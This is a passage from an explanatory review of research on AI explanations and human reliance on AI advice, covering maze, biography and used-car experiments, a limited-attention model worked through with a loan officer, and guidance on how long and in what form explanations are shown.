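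People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth ten cents, so the second difference is about two cents. The exact values are uncertain because the paper's formula for adjusting the payment would sometimes raise it after a participant had accepted a lower one. Someone who meant to accept every prediction would have no reason to give up pay for an explanation, so these choices suggest that people saw the explanations as a way to save work.

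The paper reports overreliance but not underreliance, so it shows when people accept fewer wrong predictions, but not whether they also reject more correct ones or how many ignored the AI altogether.

### When an explanation allows a check

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found an apparently opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it. The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but this benefit disappeared as decisions became harder.

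"Difficult" means something else here. A large maze takes more searching, but it has one correct exit and anyone patient enough can find it. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one and fits several professions. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI:

Difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

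The 0.2 is the share expected if people choose among the five professions at random. Difficulty is 0 if everyone picks the same profession and 0.5 if 60% do. The most common answer does not have to be correct.

When an AI highlights its route through a maze, a reader can check the whole answer by seeing whether the route crosses a wall. When an AI predicts a person's occupation from a biography, highlighted words show only what influenced the prediction. If "patients" and "hospital" pushed it towards physician, a reader who is sure the person is a surgeon can see how it went wrong, but a reader who can't decide between the two learns only that those words mattered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in this position have nothing to check the prediction against.

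| Decision | What makes it hard | What the explanation lets users check | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, highlighted route | Very little | The whole route, quickly | No clear change |
| Hard maze, highlighted route | Long search | The whole route, fairly quickly | Reduction |
| Hard maze, written route | Long search | The whole route, slowly | No clear change |
| Easy biography, highlighted words | Very little | The AI's reasons, against an answer the user already has | Apparent reduction |
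| Hard biography, highlighted words | Several plausible answers | Very little | No clear change |

The results for hard decisions are therefore compatible, since explanations helped only where they allowed a quick check. The results for easy decisions are harder to reconcile, because the cost-benefit account predicts little benefit when people can easily decide by themselves, and Zhang and colleagues had expected none. The easy biographies may have left more room for improvement than the easy mazes. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions misled people even on easy biographies, while the researchers had chosen easy mazes that hardly anyone got wrong.

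The findings may also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues found a significant interaction between difficulty and explanations for agreement with wrong predictions (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When they tested easy, medium and hard biographies separately, explanations had no significant effect in any group. Their experiment used only 14 wrong predictions. Their statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between biographies, so a few unusual biographies could have produced the interaction.

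Neither experiment varied both the effort of searching and the ambiguity of the answer. The ability to check is the most plausible explanation for the contrast, but it remains a conjecture until an experiment varies both.

Loan decisions involve both kinds of difficulty. Checking whether a stated income matches the bank statements is like solving a maze, because the answer is in the documents and an explanation that pointed to the right page would save a search. Predicting whether the applicant will repay is more like reading a difficult biography, because the answer can't be looked up.

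### Settling for a good enough answer

The cost-benefit account assumes that people can judge roughly how much effort checking will take and what they will gain from it. Bounded rationality is a less demanding view, in which people have limited time, information and mental capacity, so they often stop at the first answer that seems good enough instead of comparing all the options. Researchers call this satisficing.

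Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, looked for satisficing among 119 people with experience in machine learning, including data scientists, engineers and researchers. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about an income dataset and a model trained on it. One group had ordinary programming tools, with some code and hints, and had to produce any explanations themselves. Two groups had ready-made charts from explanation software (GAMs or SHAP), and two had interactive tools from Microsoft or Google.

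| | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1 to 7) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Charts, GAMs | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| Charts, SHAP | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's What-if Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

All four groups with explanation software finished much sooner and were less accurate. Kaur and colleagues suggest that people gave up for two reasons. The charts were easy to read and seemed to confirm what people already believed, so they saw no need to look further. The interactive tools took so much work that people stopped trying to get much out of them, and one participant complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles". Only the second reason resembles overload. A designer who looked only at the effort ratings would have preferred the charts, although they did almost nothing for accuracy.

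The groups with explanation software scored between 41% and 44%, barely better than chance. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would score 40%. These groups chose plausible answers between 55% and 65% of the time, which Kaur and colleagues read as a sign of satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer. But three of the five options were plausible, so guessing would produce 60% plausible answers. Some participants may have satisficed, and others may have been clicking at random.

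The first group may also have taken longer simply because they had to find and run code. Everyone received a $25 gift card however well they did, so the cost-benefit account would also predict quick answers from people with a ready-made chart. The experiment doesn't show which theory is right, but it does show that people can read a chart quickly and still be unable to answer questions about it.

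### Trust and responsibility

An explanation can also give users less reason to check the AI's answer, however easy checking is. If it makes the AI seem competent, they will expect to find fewer mistakes. If it makes the AI seem responsible for the outcome, a mistake will feel less like their own.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined both beliefs. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether twelve used cars were worth more than $15,000, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answers. About half also saw feature weights. The researchers altered some of the cars' data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's predictions made them slightly less accurate.

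Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the routes by which transparency might lead to harmful switches:

- directly: −0.255 (fewer harmful switches);
- through greater trust in the AI's competence: +0.211;
- through giving the AI more responsibility: +0.217;
- in total: +0.173.

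Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist bad advice but also builds trust and shifts responsibility, and that these two effects outweigh the benefit. They found no comparable routes to helpful switches, and call this a paradox of explainable AI. The totals look less paradoxical, because perceived transparency was linked to helpful switches (+0.174) about as strongly as to harmful ones. This suggests that people who found the AI transparent followed it more in general.

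The researchers randomized only the explanation, and its correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, below the threshold of about 0.14 for statistical significance with 200 people. Participants gave their ratings after all twelve decisions, so people who had often followed the AI may have called it competent and responsible because they had followed it. The direct benefit is barely significant (p = 0.045) and appears only after adjusting for two ratings closely related to transparency. The experiment gives some correlational support to the reasonable hypothesis that trust and responsibility reduce checking, but it does not show that explanations cause the effect.

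### How well people know their own limits

People need some idea of how good they are at a task to choose sensibly between checking the AI's answer, accepting it and working alone. Alufaisan and colleagues found that participants tended to be more accurate on the decisions they felt more confident about (a correlation of 0.48 within individuals). In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the more confident participants tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25).

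The two figures measure different things. People may know which of their answers are likely to be wrong without knowing how they compare with others. Feedback may also matter, since Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right. A loan officer gets far less feedback, and gets it months later, so her confidence could become a much poorer guide to her accuracy.

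People who misjudge their own ability may rely on AI too much or too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that people who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on an AI more in unfamiliar cases because they thought their own performance was worse there. This can lead to overreliance, since AI systems often do worse on cases unlike their training data.

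People also seem to have a poor sense of how much they are relying on the AI. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted many more wrong predictions as decisions got harder, but their ratings of how much they had thought about the AI's prediction hardly changed. Only 91 of the 200 participants gave these ratings. If the finding holds more widely, asking users whether they check the AI's predictions will reveal little about whether they do.

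### Accepting the prediction or deciding alone

Someone who stops reading an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the AI's prediction or work alone. The cost-benefit account allows for both, but the maze experiments did not measure how many people did each, so what follows is partly conjecture.

The earlier example suggests that distrusting an AI isn't enough reason to work alone. If the loan officer thought the AI was right only 60% of the time, accepting its prediction would be worth 18 minutes to her, working alone 19, and checking with the long explanation 22.6, so her distrust should make her read the explanation. She would ignore it only if it took more than 8.6 minutes to use, or if she thought it wouldn't help her find mistakes. People who distrust an AI may well distrust its explanations too, but the maze experiments can't test this because the researchers designed them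 to keep trust constant.

The kind of expertise a reader has should also matter. Kaur and colleagues found that experience with machine learning and explanation software did not prevent satisficing, though it made people slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer that the charts made look obvious. Knowledge of the subject may be more useful. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which feature-based explanations improved appropriate reliance on a task people knew more about, but not on one they knew less about. An experienced loan officer has more knowledge to check the panel against. She can also judge an application faster without it, so if she stops reading it, she is probably more likely than a novice to decide alone.

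Time pressure makes slow options less attractive, which can lead to overreliance in one setting and underreliance in another. In Padmakumar and colleagues' study, developers handed more of their work to the AI when time was short, presumably because letting it write the code was faster. For a doctor who has already chosen a drug, overriding an alert is faster than reconsidering the order.

This suggests the hypothesis that people who stop reading an explanation keep their own answer if they have already made up their minds, and otherwise take the AI's. The participants in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, since they mostly kept their first answers. So does a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which, as Vasconcelos and colleagues report, cognitive forcing made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer right ones.

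None of these experiments looked separately at people who skipped the explanation. The bank could do so by asking a random half of its officers to record a provisional decision before the panel appears, and logging which officers in both groups open it. If the hypothesis is right, among officers who never open the panel, those who recorded a decision first will mostly keep it, and the rest will mostly follow the score.

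## A mathematical model of limited attention and AI explanations

In the earlier loan example, checking took a fixed number of minutes and gave a fixed accuracy. A real loan officer can check a lot or a little, and the AI's output affects how much she checks. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt model this choice mathematically. Their work is purely theoretical, but it shows how one explanation could reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

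### The person, the AI and the explanation

A person has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will default. The answer is "yes" with prior probability μ. The AI predicts yes or no. With probability θ, it is reliable on this case and its prediction is right. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time.

The person can't see whether the AI is guessing, but the explanation gives a clue by looking either sound or doubtful. The clue is correct with probability ξ. At ξ = 1/2 it gives no information, and at ξ = 1 it always reveals whether the AI is guessing, though not whether the guess is right.

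The person combines all this into a belief, then decides how closely to examine the case. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Attention costs λ for each unit of uncertainty it removes, and the model measures the uncertainty of a belief b by its entropy:

H(b) = −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b)

Entropy is zero when the person is certain and highest, at 0.69, when the chances are even. With λ = 0.5, becoming certain about an even question would take effort equal to 0.35, about a third of the value of the right answer. A complex task or time pressure raises λ. Low stakes also raise it, because λ measures effort relative to the value of being right.

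Removing the last traces of doubt costs more than it gains, so the person stops examining the case when belief in "yes" reaches one of two limits:

Lower limit = 1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Upper limit = e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Someone whose belief is already outside the limits answers without examining the case. These limits come from a general result by the economists Matějka and McKay (2015). *Human and Machine*, an earlier model of AI advice by the same researchers, also used this result.

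### A worked case with a useless explanation

Let μ, θ and λ all equal 0.5. Half the applicants would default, and the AI is right about 75% of all applicants: the half where it is reliable and half of the rest. Since e² is about 7.39, the limits are 11.9% and 88.1%. An officer working alone would start from even chances, examine each application until she reached a limit, and be right 88.1% of the time.

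Now suppose she sees the AI's prediction with a useless explanation (ξ = 1/2).

1. The AI predicts a default. In half of such cases it is reliable, and in the other half it is guessing and right half the time. Her belief in a default is therefore 75%.
2. This is between the limits, so she examines the application. She will end at the upper limit with some probability p. Her final beliefs must average out to the belief she started with, so 0.881p + 0.119(1 − p) = 0.75, which gives p = 0.828.
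3. At the upper limit she accepts the prediction and is wrong 11.9% of the time. Overreliance is 0.828 × 0.119 = 9.9% of decisions.
4. At the lower limit she rejects the prediction and is again wrong 11.9% of the time. Underreliance is 0.172 × 0.119 = 2.0%.
5. Her accuracy is the remaining 88.1%.

By symmetry, the figures are the same for predictions of "no default". These percentages are shares of all decisions. Overreliance occurs in 39% of the cases where the AI is wrong, and underreliance in 2.7% of the cases where it is right.

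She is no more accurate with the AI than without it, but the prediction saves her effort. In the model, effort equals λ times the fall in her entropy from start to end. Without the prediction, that is 0.5 × (0.693 − 0.365) = 0.164. With it, that is 0.5 × (0.562 − 0.365) = 0.099. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that this AI was useless.

### Making the explanation more revealing

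With these values of μ and θ, half the explanations look sound and half look doubtful. The general formulas for her belief that the prediction is right then simplify to:

Belief after a sound-looking explanation = (1 + ξ) / 2

Belief after a doubtful-looking explanation = 1 − ξ/2

Repeating the calculation for different values of ξ gives this table, in which 100 is her effort with a useless explanation.

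| ξ | Belief if it looks sound | Belief if it looks doubtful | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 88.1% | 100 |
| 0.70 | 85% | 65% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 88.1% | 86 |
| 0.76 | 88% | 62% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 88.1% | 76 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 55% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 91.5% | 82 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 94.0% | 83 |

At ξ = 0.7 the explanation does affect her. When it looks sound, she is more inclined to follow the AI, and her errors are 11.4% overreliance and 0.5% underreliance. When it looks doubtful, they are 8.3% overreliance and 3.6% underreliance. As long as she examines every case, the two changes cancel exactly, so the averages are still 9.9% and 2.0%.

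They stop cancelling when an explanation that looks sound raises her belief to the upper limit, which happens when (1 + ξ)/2 = 0.881, or ξ = 0.76. Beyond that point, she accepts predictions whose explanations look sound without examining the application, and fewer of those predictions are wrong as explanations become more revealing.

At ξ = 1, every prediction that looks sound is right, so she makes no errors in that half of her cases. In the other half, she knows the AI is guessing, so she returns to even chances and examines the application as if she had no AI. She gets 11.9% of those cases wrong, split equally between accepting wrong guesses and rejecting right ones. Each type of error therefore occurs in 6.0% of those cases, or 3.0% of all decisions.

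Underreliance rises because a guess is still right half the time. Once the user knows that the AI is guessing, she ignores its answer and sometimes rejects a right one. Below ξ = 0.76, sound-looking explanations offset this by stopping her from rejecting other right predictions. Above 0.76, she already accepts every prediction that has a sound-looking explanation, so nothing offsets the rise.

The overreliance that remains at ξ = 1 is coincidental. It amounts to 11.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, equal to her error rate when she works alone. Boyacı and colleagues propose a correction for coincidence, but here it would put coincidental overreliance at 6.0% of decisions, twice the true figure. The estimate is too high because the correction treats the AI's prediction as unrelated to the right answer.

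### When a better explanation means more work

In the table, effort falls until ξ reaches 0.76, because the explanation replaces some of the officer's work, and then rises slowly. It doesn't return to 100 in the table, but it can go well above 100 when the cost of attention is higher.

Suppose the officer is in a hurry and λ is 0.8. Her upper limit falls to 77.7%. With a useless explanation she starts at 75%, so she barely looks at the application before accepting most predictions, and her effort is only 0.026. A perfect explanation saves her that small effort in half the cases. In the other half, she learns that the AI is guessing, so she is back to even chances and examining the application takes an effort of 0.130. Her average effort rises to 0.065, two and a half times what it was with a useless explanation. When μ and θ are 0.5, a perfect explanation requires more effort than a useless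 one if λ is above about 0.59.

According to *Beyond the Black Box*, people need explanations most in these circumstances, when they are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the AI. The added work isn't information overload, because decisions improve. In the example, the hurried officer's accuracy rises from 77.7% to 88.9%. The online appendix proves that accuracy minus the cost of effort always rises with ξ when reading takes no effort, so the extra work is worthwhile by the officer's own measure.

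The model covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't account for the bank's officer getting more tired over thirty applications. It also implies that explanations matter least when the stakes are high, because people then check carefully anyway. With λ = 0.25, a perfect explanation would raise accuracy only from 98.2% to 99.1%.

In the researchers' earlier model, machine predictions always made people more accurate but often increased their effort, according to ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023). In the worked case here, by contrast, the prediction alone saves effort without improving accuracy.

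### Adding a cost of reading

ξ measures how revealing an explanation is, which has nothing to do with its length. A three-word warning that the AI is guessing could have a ξ of 1, and a page of text could have a ξ of 1/2. Reading is also free in the main model, so nobody in it can be overloaded by an explanation. The only thing that costs attention is examining the case.

Boyacı and colleagues relax this in an extension, where understanding the explanation has its own cost, λₑ:

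Reading cost = λₑ × (average uncertainty before the explanation − average uncertainty after it)

They illustrate λₑ with the mazes from Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, in which a highlighted route would have a low λₑ and a list of directions a high one. The person decides in advance whether reading is worth it. Here is the calculation for the officer with λ = 0.5 and λₑ = 0.4:

| | ξ = 0.90 | ξ = 1.00 |
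|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Effort saved on the application | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Cost of reading | 0.048 | 0.086 |
| Does she read it? | Yes | No |
| Overreliance | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 88.1% |

She makes worse decisions with the better explanation because she skips it. She switches to skipping it at a ξ of about 0.96, where her accuracy drops abruptly to its level without an explanation. This formalizes the earlier example in which the bank lengthened its panel and the officer stopped using it.

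The bank could make the explanation less informative, but it would do better to make it easier to read. If λₑ were below 0.35, she would read even the perfect explanation. The model can also represent padding, as a higher λₑ for the same ξ. The formula is less convincing for an explanation that reveals nothing, because it sets the reading effort to zero however long the explanation is. A real reader has to spend time reading such an explanation to find out that it is useless.

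In the extension, an explanation also can't leave anyone worse off than having none, because people skip whatever isn't worth reading. That fits cases where people disregard explanations, but not the apartment experiments, in which visible coefficients made people correct an inflated price less than they did with a black box. Those participants either didn't foresee the harm or didn't know how to avoid it. Chan also found that people undervalue explanations even when these improve their accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that they choose what to read as well as the extension assumes.

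A further extension adds the effort of understanding the AI's whole output, including its prediction. If this takes enough effort, the person ignores the AI completely. In the worked case, the officer would still be right 88.1% of the time. She would underrely in 8.9% of cases and appear to overrely in 3.0%, where her own wrong decision happened to match the AI's. In the model, then, someone who skips only the explanation mostly overrelies, while someone who also ignores the prediction mostly underrelies.

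### What else the model assumes

The person in the model knows μ, θ and ξ and gives each explanation the weight it deserves, so they never fall for a fluent explanation of a wrong answer. However, in Spillner and colleagues' study, people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the model, such explanations would have a ξ near 1/2 and no effect on reliance, but in the study they seem to have had a large effect.

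The model's AI is also either perfect or guessing, and few real systems are so simple. Boyacı and colleagues test a version in which a reliable AI makes more mistakes when its explanation looks sound, to represent systems that are less accurate because they were made explainable. The more such mistakes it makes, the less a revealing explanation improves accuracy. If the error rate in those cases is 10%, there is always some range of ξ in which explanations increase the person's effort, even if attention comes easily.

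The model predicts that a moderately revealing explanation will make people decide faster without changing their errors. To test this, researchers would need to record decision times and estimate ξ separately, for example by asking people to judge from the explanation alone whether the AI is reliable. Without that estimate, they could explain almost any result afterwards by choosing a suitable ξ.

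### The transparency paradox

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, centre their theory on the burden of reading explanations. They propose that an explanation leads users to question their own judgement, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control over the decision ("autonomy"). When autonomy falls below a certain point, the user stops working with the AI.

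In the theory, autonomy changes continuously, partly at random. Its average growth rate, written here as g, depends on the amount of information I:

g(I) = g₀ − βI − γI²

The first term is the user's natural recovery, and the other two are the cost of processing information, which accelerates as I increases. Growth is zero at:

I* = (−β + √(β² + 4γg₀)) / 2γ

In an invented example where g₀ is 0.04 per minute, β is 0.01 and γ is 0.005, I* is 2. At an information level of 4, g is −0.08 per minute, and average autonomy falls to 45% of its starting value in ten minutes.

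I* looks like a safe limit on explanation, but the theory's own formula for quitting shows that it isn't one. If A₀ is the user's starting autonomy, B the level at which they quit and σ the size of the random fluctuations, the formula is:

Expected time until quitting = ln(A₀/B) / (σ²/2 − g(I))

It applies whenever g is below σ²/2, which includes some positive values of g. Suppose σ is 0.3 and users quit when their autonomy falls to half its starting value. They would last 5.5 minutes on average at level 4, 15 minutes at level 2 and 139 minutes with no information. Less information delays quitting, but every user in this example eventually quits.

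The theory assumes much of the paradox it is meant to explain. In its formula, Q(I) = Qmax × I × exp(−β_Q I²), decision quality rises and then falls as information increases, regardless of what happens to autonomy. Margondai and Mouloua report simulations in which adjusting the amount of explanation to the user's state works better than always showing the maximum or the minimum. This result follows from the equations, and it can't show that people actually behave this way.

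The human evidence Margondai and Mouloua cite is thin. In a 2021 study of physicians by Wanner and colleagues, explanations of the whole model took a lot of mental effort and were associated with 55% performance, while explanations of single cases took little effort and were associated with 81% to 87%. The two kinds of explanation differed in content as well as difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the quantity of explanation lowered performance. Margondai and Mouloua also credit the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with finding that too much transparency impairs performance, but that experiment tested cognitive forcing and only weakly supports a claim about quantity.

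An experiment with more than 1,100 gig workers comes closer to the theory. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* reports that explanations helped the workers accept algorithmic decisions up to a point, but that further layers of explanation overwhelmed them and reduced their trust. However, the workers were subject to the decisions, and the experiment measured acceptance and working relationships. It therefore provides little evidence about whether extra explanation would lead someone using AI advice to make more mistakes.

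Margondai and Mouloua do make predictions that researchers could check. People given more information should stop using the AI sooner, and people with more working memory should keep using it longer. Their theory also predicts that if the loan officer reads long explanations all morning, she will be more likely to abandon the AI in the afternoon, while the limited-attention model predicts no change unless λ rises. The bank could test this by giving some officers long explanations in the morning and short ones in the afternoon, and the rest the reverse.

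### What an ideal reader could gain

The officer in the worked case benefits from an explanation only because attention takes effort. If λ fell towards zero, her limits would move to 0% and 100%. She would then get every case right by examining it, and no explanation could improve on that.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a more general result in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They imagine an ideal reader who sees all the facts of the case and the AI's prediction, and who knows exactly how these relate to the right answer. An explanation calculated from those facts and that prediction gives this reader no new information, much as an average gives none to someone who has all the numbers and can work it out. If the reader has all the AI's inputs, even the prediction adds no information.

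Explanations can still help real people, who don't extract everything from the facts. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* suggests that an explanation could help by letting people compare how the AI uses each fact with how they would use it. The loan officer who knows that the bank's payment system failed makes this comparison when she sees "missed payment +11". The AI doesn't know about the failure, so she might improve on its prediction even if it has used its own data perfectly.

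Guo and colleagues separate three values that a designer might want to know:

- The theoretical value is how much better the ideal reader does with the facts of each case than by giving the same best answer every time. It is the same for every explanation, since it depends only on the task.
- The complementary value is how much better the ideal reader does with the facts than with only the decisions people make before they see an explanation. If it is small, people are already using nearly everything the facts can tell them.
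- The behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they receive the explanation, which requires a randomised experiment.

They applied these measures to two older experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People did this poorly without explanations, which left a lot of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so most of the benefit may have come from something other than the information in the highlights, such as closer attention to the text.

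The other was the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The reanalysis suggests this was because most kinds of explanation would have added almost nothing for an ideal reader who already had people's own decisions. Such an explanation can fail without overloading anyone, and shortening it wouldn't help.

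*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues object that this counts only what an explanation reveals directly, when an explanation might also help people make better use of the facts they already have. In the fake-review experiment, most of the potential benefit lay in those facts. The limited-attention model also suggests that full verification isn't necessary. A sound-looking explanation proves the AI's answer right only when ξ is 1, but in the worked case explanations improve the officer's accuracy at a ξ of 0.9, because they show her where checking is worthwhile.

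Guo and colleagues recommend collecting people's decisions without explanations before choosing what to show them. The bank would have officers judge old applications with only the AI's prediction, then estimate whether the panel contains information about repayment that their decisions don't already reflect. With too few past cases, the bank could mistake chance patterns for information, and the estimate can't be used to predict whether officers will read the panel. It could still save the bank from running a long experiment on an explanation that gives officers no new information.

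## Choosing how much to explain and in what form

Before deciding how long an explanation should be, a designer needs to know what the user has to check. The loan officer can check whether the facts behind the score are right and whether she has relevant information that the AI lacks, but she can't look up whether the applicant will repay.

Her feature weights show which facts are most worth checking. Without the 14 points for income, the score of 71 would fall to 57, and without the 11 for the missed payment it would fall to the cut-off of 60. Without the 4 for loan size it would still be 67. A mistake about income or the missed payment could therefore change the recommendation on its own, but a mistake about loan size probably could not. This is only a rough guide, since correcting one fact can change the weights of the others.

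By this reasoning the panel needs two facts, but with only those two the officer would see nothing but reasons to decline. Although the six years in one job can't bring the score below the cut-off, they are the only item in the applicant's favour, so there is a good case for adding them as a third line.

The quickest form depends on the check:

| What the user needs to check | A form that should make it quick |
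|---|---|
| Whether a recorded fact is right | The fact, with a link to the document it came from |
| Whether the AI lacks a fact that the user knows | A short list of the facts it used |
| Whether the AI does well on cases like this one | Its past predictions for similar cases, with the real outcomes |
| Whether a complete answer, such as a route, is right | The answer drawn on the map itself |

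The last row has direct support from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that highlighting a route through a hard maze reduced overreliance but describing it in writing did not. The other rows are inferred from what each check involves, so a designer would have to test them.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation is sound if nothing in it is false and complete if nothing is missing. Both are matters of degree. Leaving the loan size off the officer's panel would make the explanation less complete but not false. Presenting the remaining facts as the full basis for the score would make it unsound, because they add up to 67, not 71. A line reading "other facts +4" would fix this and take almost no time to read.

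In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations and examined how well 17 participants understood the way it chose songs. More complete explanations helped participants understand the system, and participants also found them more worth the effort of reading. Very unsound explanations, which oversimplified the recommender, were more mentally demanding and reduced participants' trust.

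This is an argument against always shortening explanations. A reader who gets an incomplete explanation may have to work harder to make sense of it, and may conclude that explanations aren't worth reading. But the experiment had only 17 people in four groups, or about four in each, so it offers only tentative support for this argument.

The later *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) advises designers to make explanations sound and complete without overwhelming the user. The researchers built an email sorter on these principles. It showed which words had counted towards each prediction and let users change how much a word counted. Among 77 participants, those with the prototype understood the system 52% better than those with an ordinary version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The two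 versions differed in both explanations and controls, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

A more recent experiment found a disadvantage of complete explanations. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had participants run an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. In each of 30 rounds, participants made their own estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and chose between the two. The analysis covered 609 people, including a group without AI.

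| What participants learned about the AI | Rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its running profit beside their own | 48.2% |

People with the fullest explanation followed the AI less than people with only general information (p = 0.015). Most of them would have done better to follow it, since only 8.5% of participants earned more than the AI. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation made people think they could do it better themselves. Overload could also explain the result, but it is less likely because the experiment included questions to make sure people understood the explanations.

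The two lines of work measured different things. Users of the email sorter needed to understand it to correct it, and the controls let them act on what they had learned. The bread-shop managers had no way to improve the AI's calculation, so they could only choose between its number and their own. A loan officer is in between, because she can't change the weights but can find a wrong fact. Knowing which facts the AI used helps her do that, though knowing how its algorithm works probably doesn't.

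### Trading accuracy against the load of a chart

Some models are simple enough for charts to show everything they do. A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate contribution from each input, and a curve shows how each contribution varies as the input changes. The income curve for a loan model might fall steeply up to £25,000 and then level off. The explanation is completely sound, but following eleven curves is a lot of work for a reader.

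Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, looked for a way to reduce that work by a chosen amount. They counted the load of a chart in visual chunks, which are pieces that a reader takes in as one unit, and calibrated the count against how long people took to read. A bent curve contains more chunks than a straight line. Their method combines the curves of a GAM with the straight lines of a simpler model and leaves some inputs out. In simplified form, it looks for the model with the lowest total cost:

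Cost = prediction error + w × number of chunks

The designer chooses the weight w. When w is zero, only accuracy matters and the method keeps the curves. As w rises, the method straightens or removes the curves that contribute least relative to the space they take up.

Suppose that a curve costs five chunks and a straight line two (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Chunks saved by straightening its curve | Accuracy lost |
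|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 3.0 points |
| Years in job | 3 | 0.2 points |
| Loan size | 3 | 0.1 points |

Straightening the curves for years in job and loan size would cut the load from 15 chunks to 9 and lose about 0.3 points of accuracy. Straightening the income curve too would remove only three more chunks and lose ten times as much accuracy. The best chart for this bank would therefore keep the curve for income and use straight lines for the other two. In tests with users, Abdul and colleagues found that such mixtures could reduce load without reducing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding load.

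The bank could also keep its complicated model and draw a simpler chart, which would be easier to read but partly false. COGAM simplifies both the model and the chart. This makes the predictions slightly worse, but the bank can measure how much worse before it decides.

The number of chunks in a chart indicates how long it takes to read, but not whether the reader can judge the prediction afterwards. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the groups given ready-made GAM charts finished quickly but answered barely better than chance.

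### Which kinds of complexity take time

Written rules can be complex in several ways, and some cost the reader much more than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), by Lage and colleagues, measured how long people took to answer questions correctly from explanations about recipes and about clinical treatment. The figures are probably seconds:

| Added to the explanation | Extra time, clinical | Extra time, recipes |
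|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| One more term in the output | 2.35 | 1.57 |
| One more new concept | 6.04 | 5.88 |
| One more repetition of a term | 1.90 (could be chance) | 0.88 (could be chance) |

A new concept therefore added as much time as five or six extra lines. People were also faster when the explanation wrote out the conditions behind a concept each time than when it defined the concept separately and then used its name. The difference was 13 in the clinical task and about 8 in the recipe task. Defining a term once and reusing it, as programmers and lawyers learn to do, means that someone who reads a rule only once has to look up the definition and remember it. On the loan officer's panel, "missed a payment in the last 12 months" is likely to be quicker to read than "adverse credit event" with a definition below it.

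In two experiments, people also took longer to answer questions about what would happen if an input changed than to predict the output. This is a reason to show users a counterfactual when they need one, rather than leave them to work it out from a rule.

A similar earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that longer and more complex explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied, but had much less effect on accuracy. That small effect on accuracy depends on people taking the extra time. An officer who has to stop after 40 seconds can't do that, so the same complexity may lead to mistakes or skipped text.

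### No, partial and full explanations

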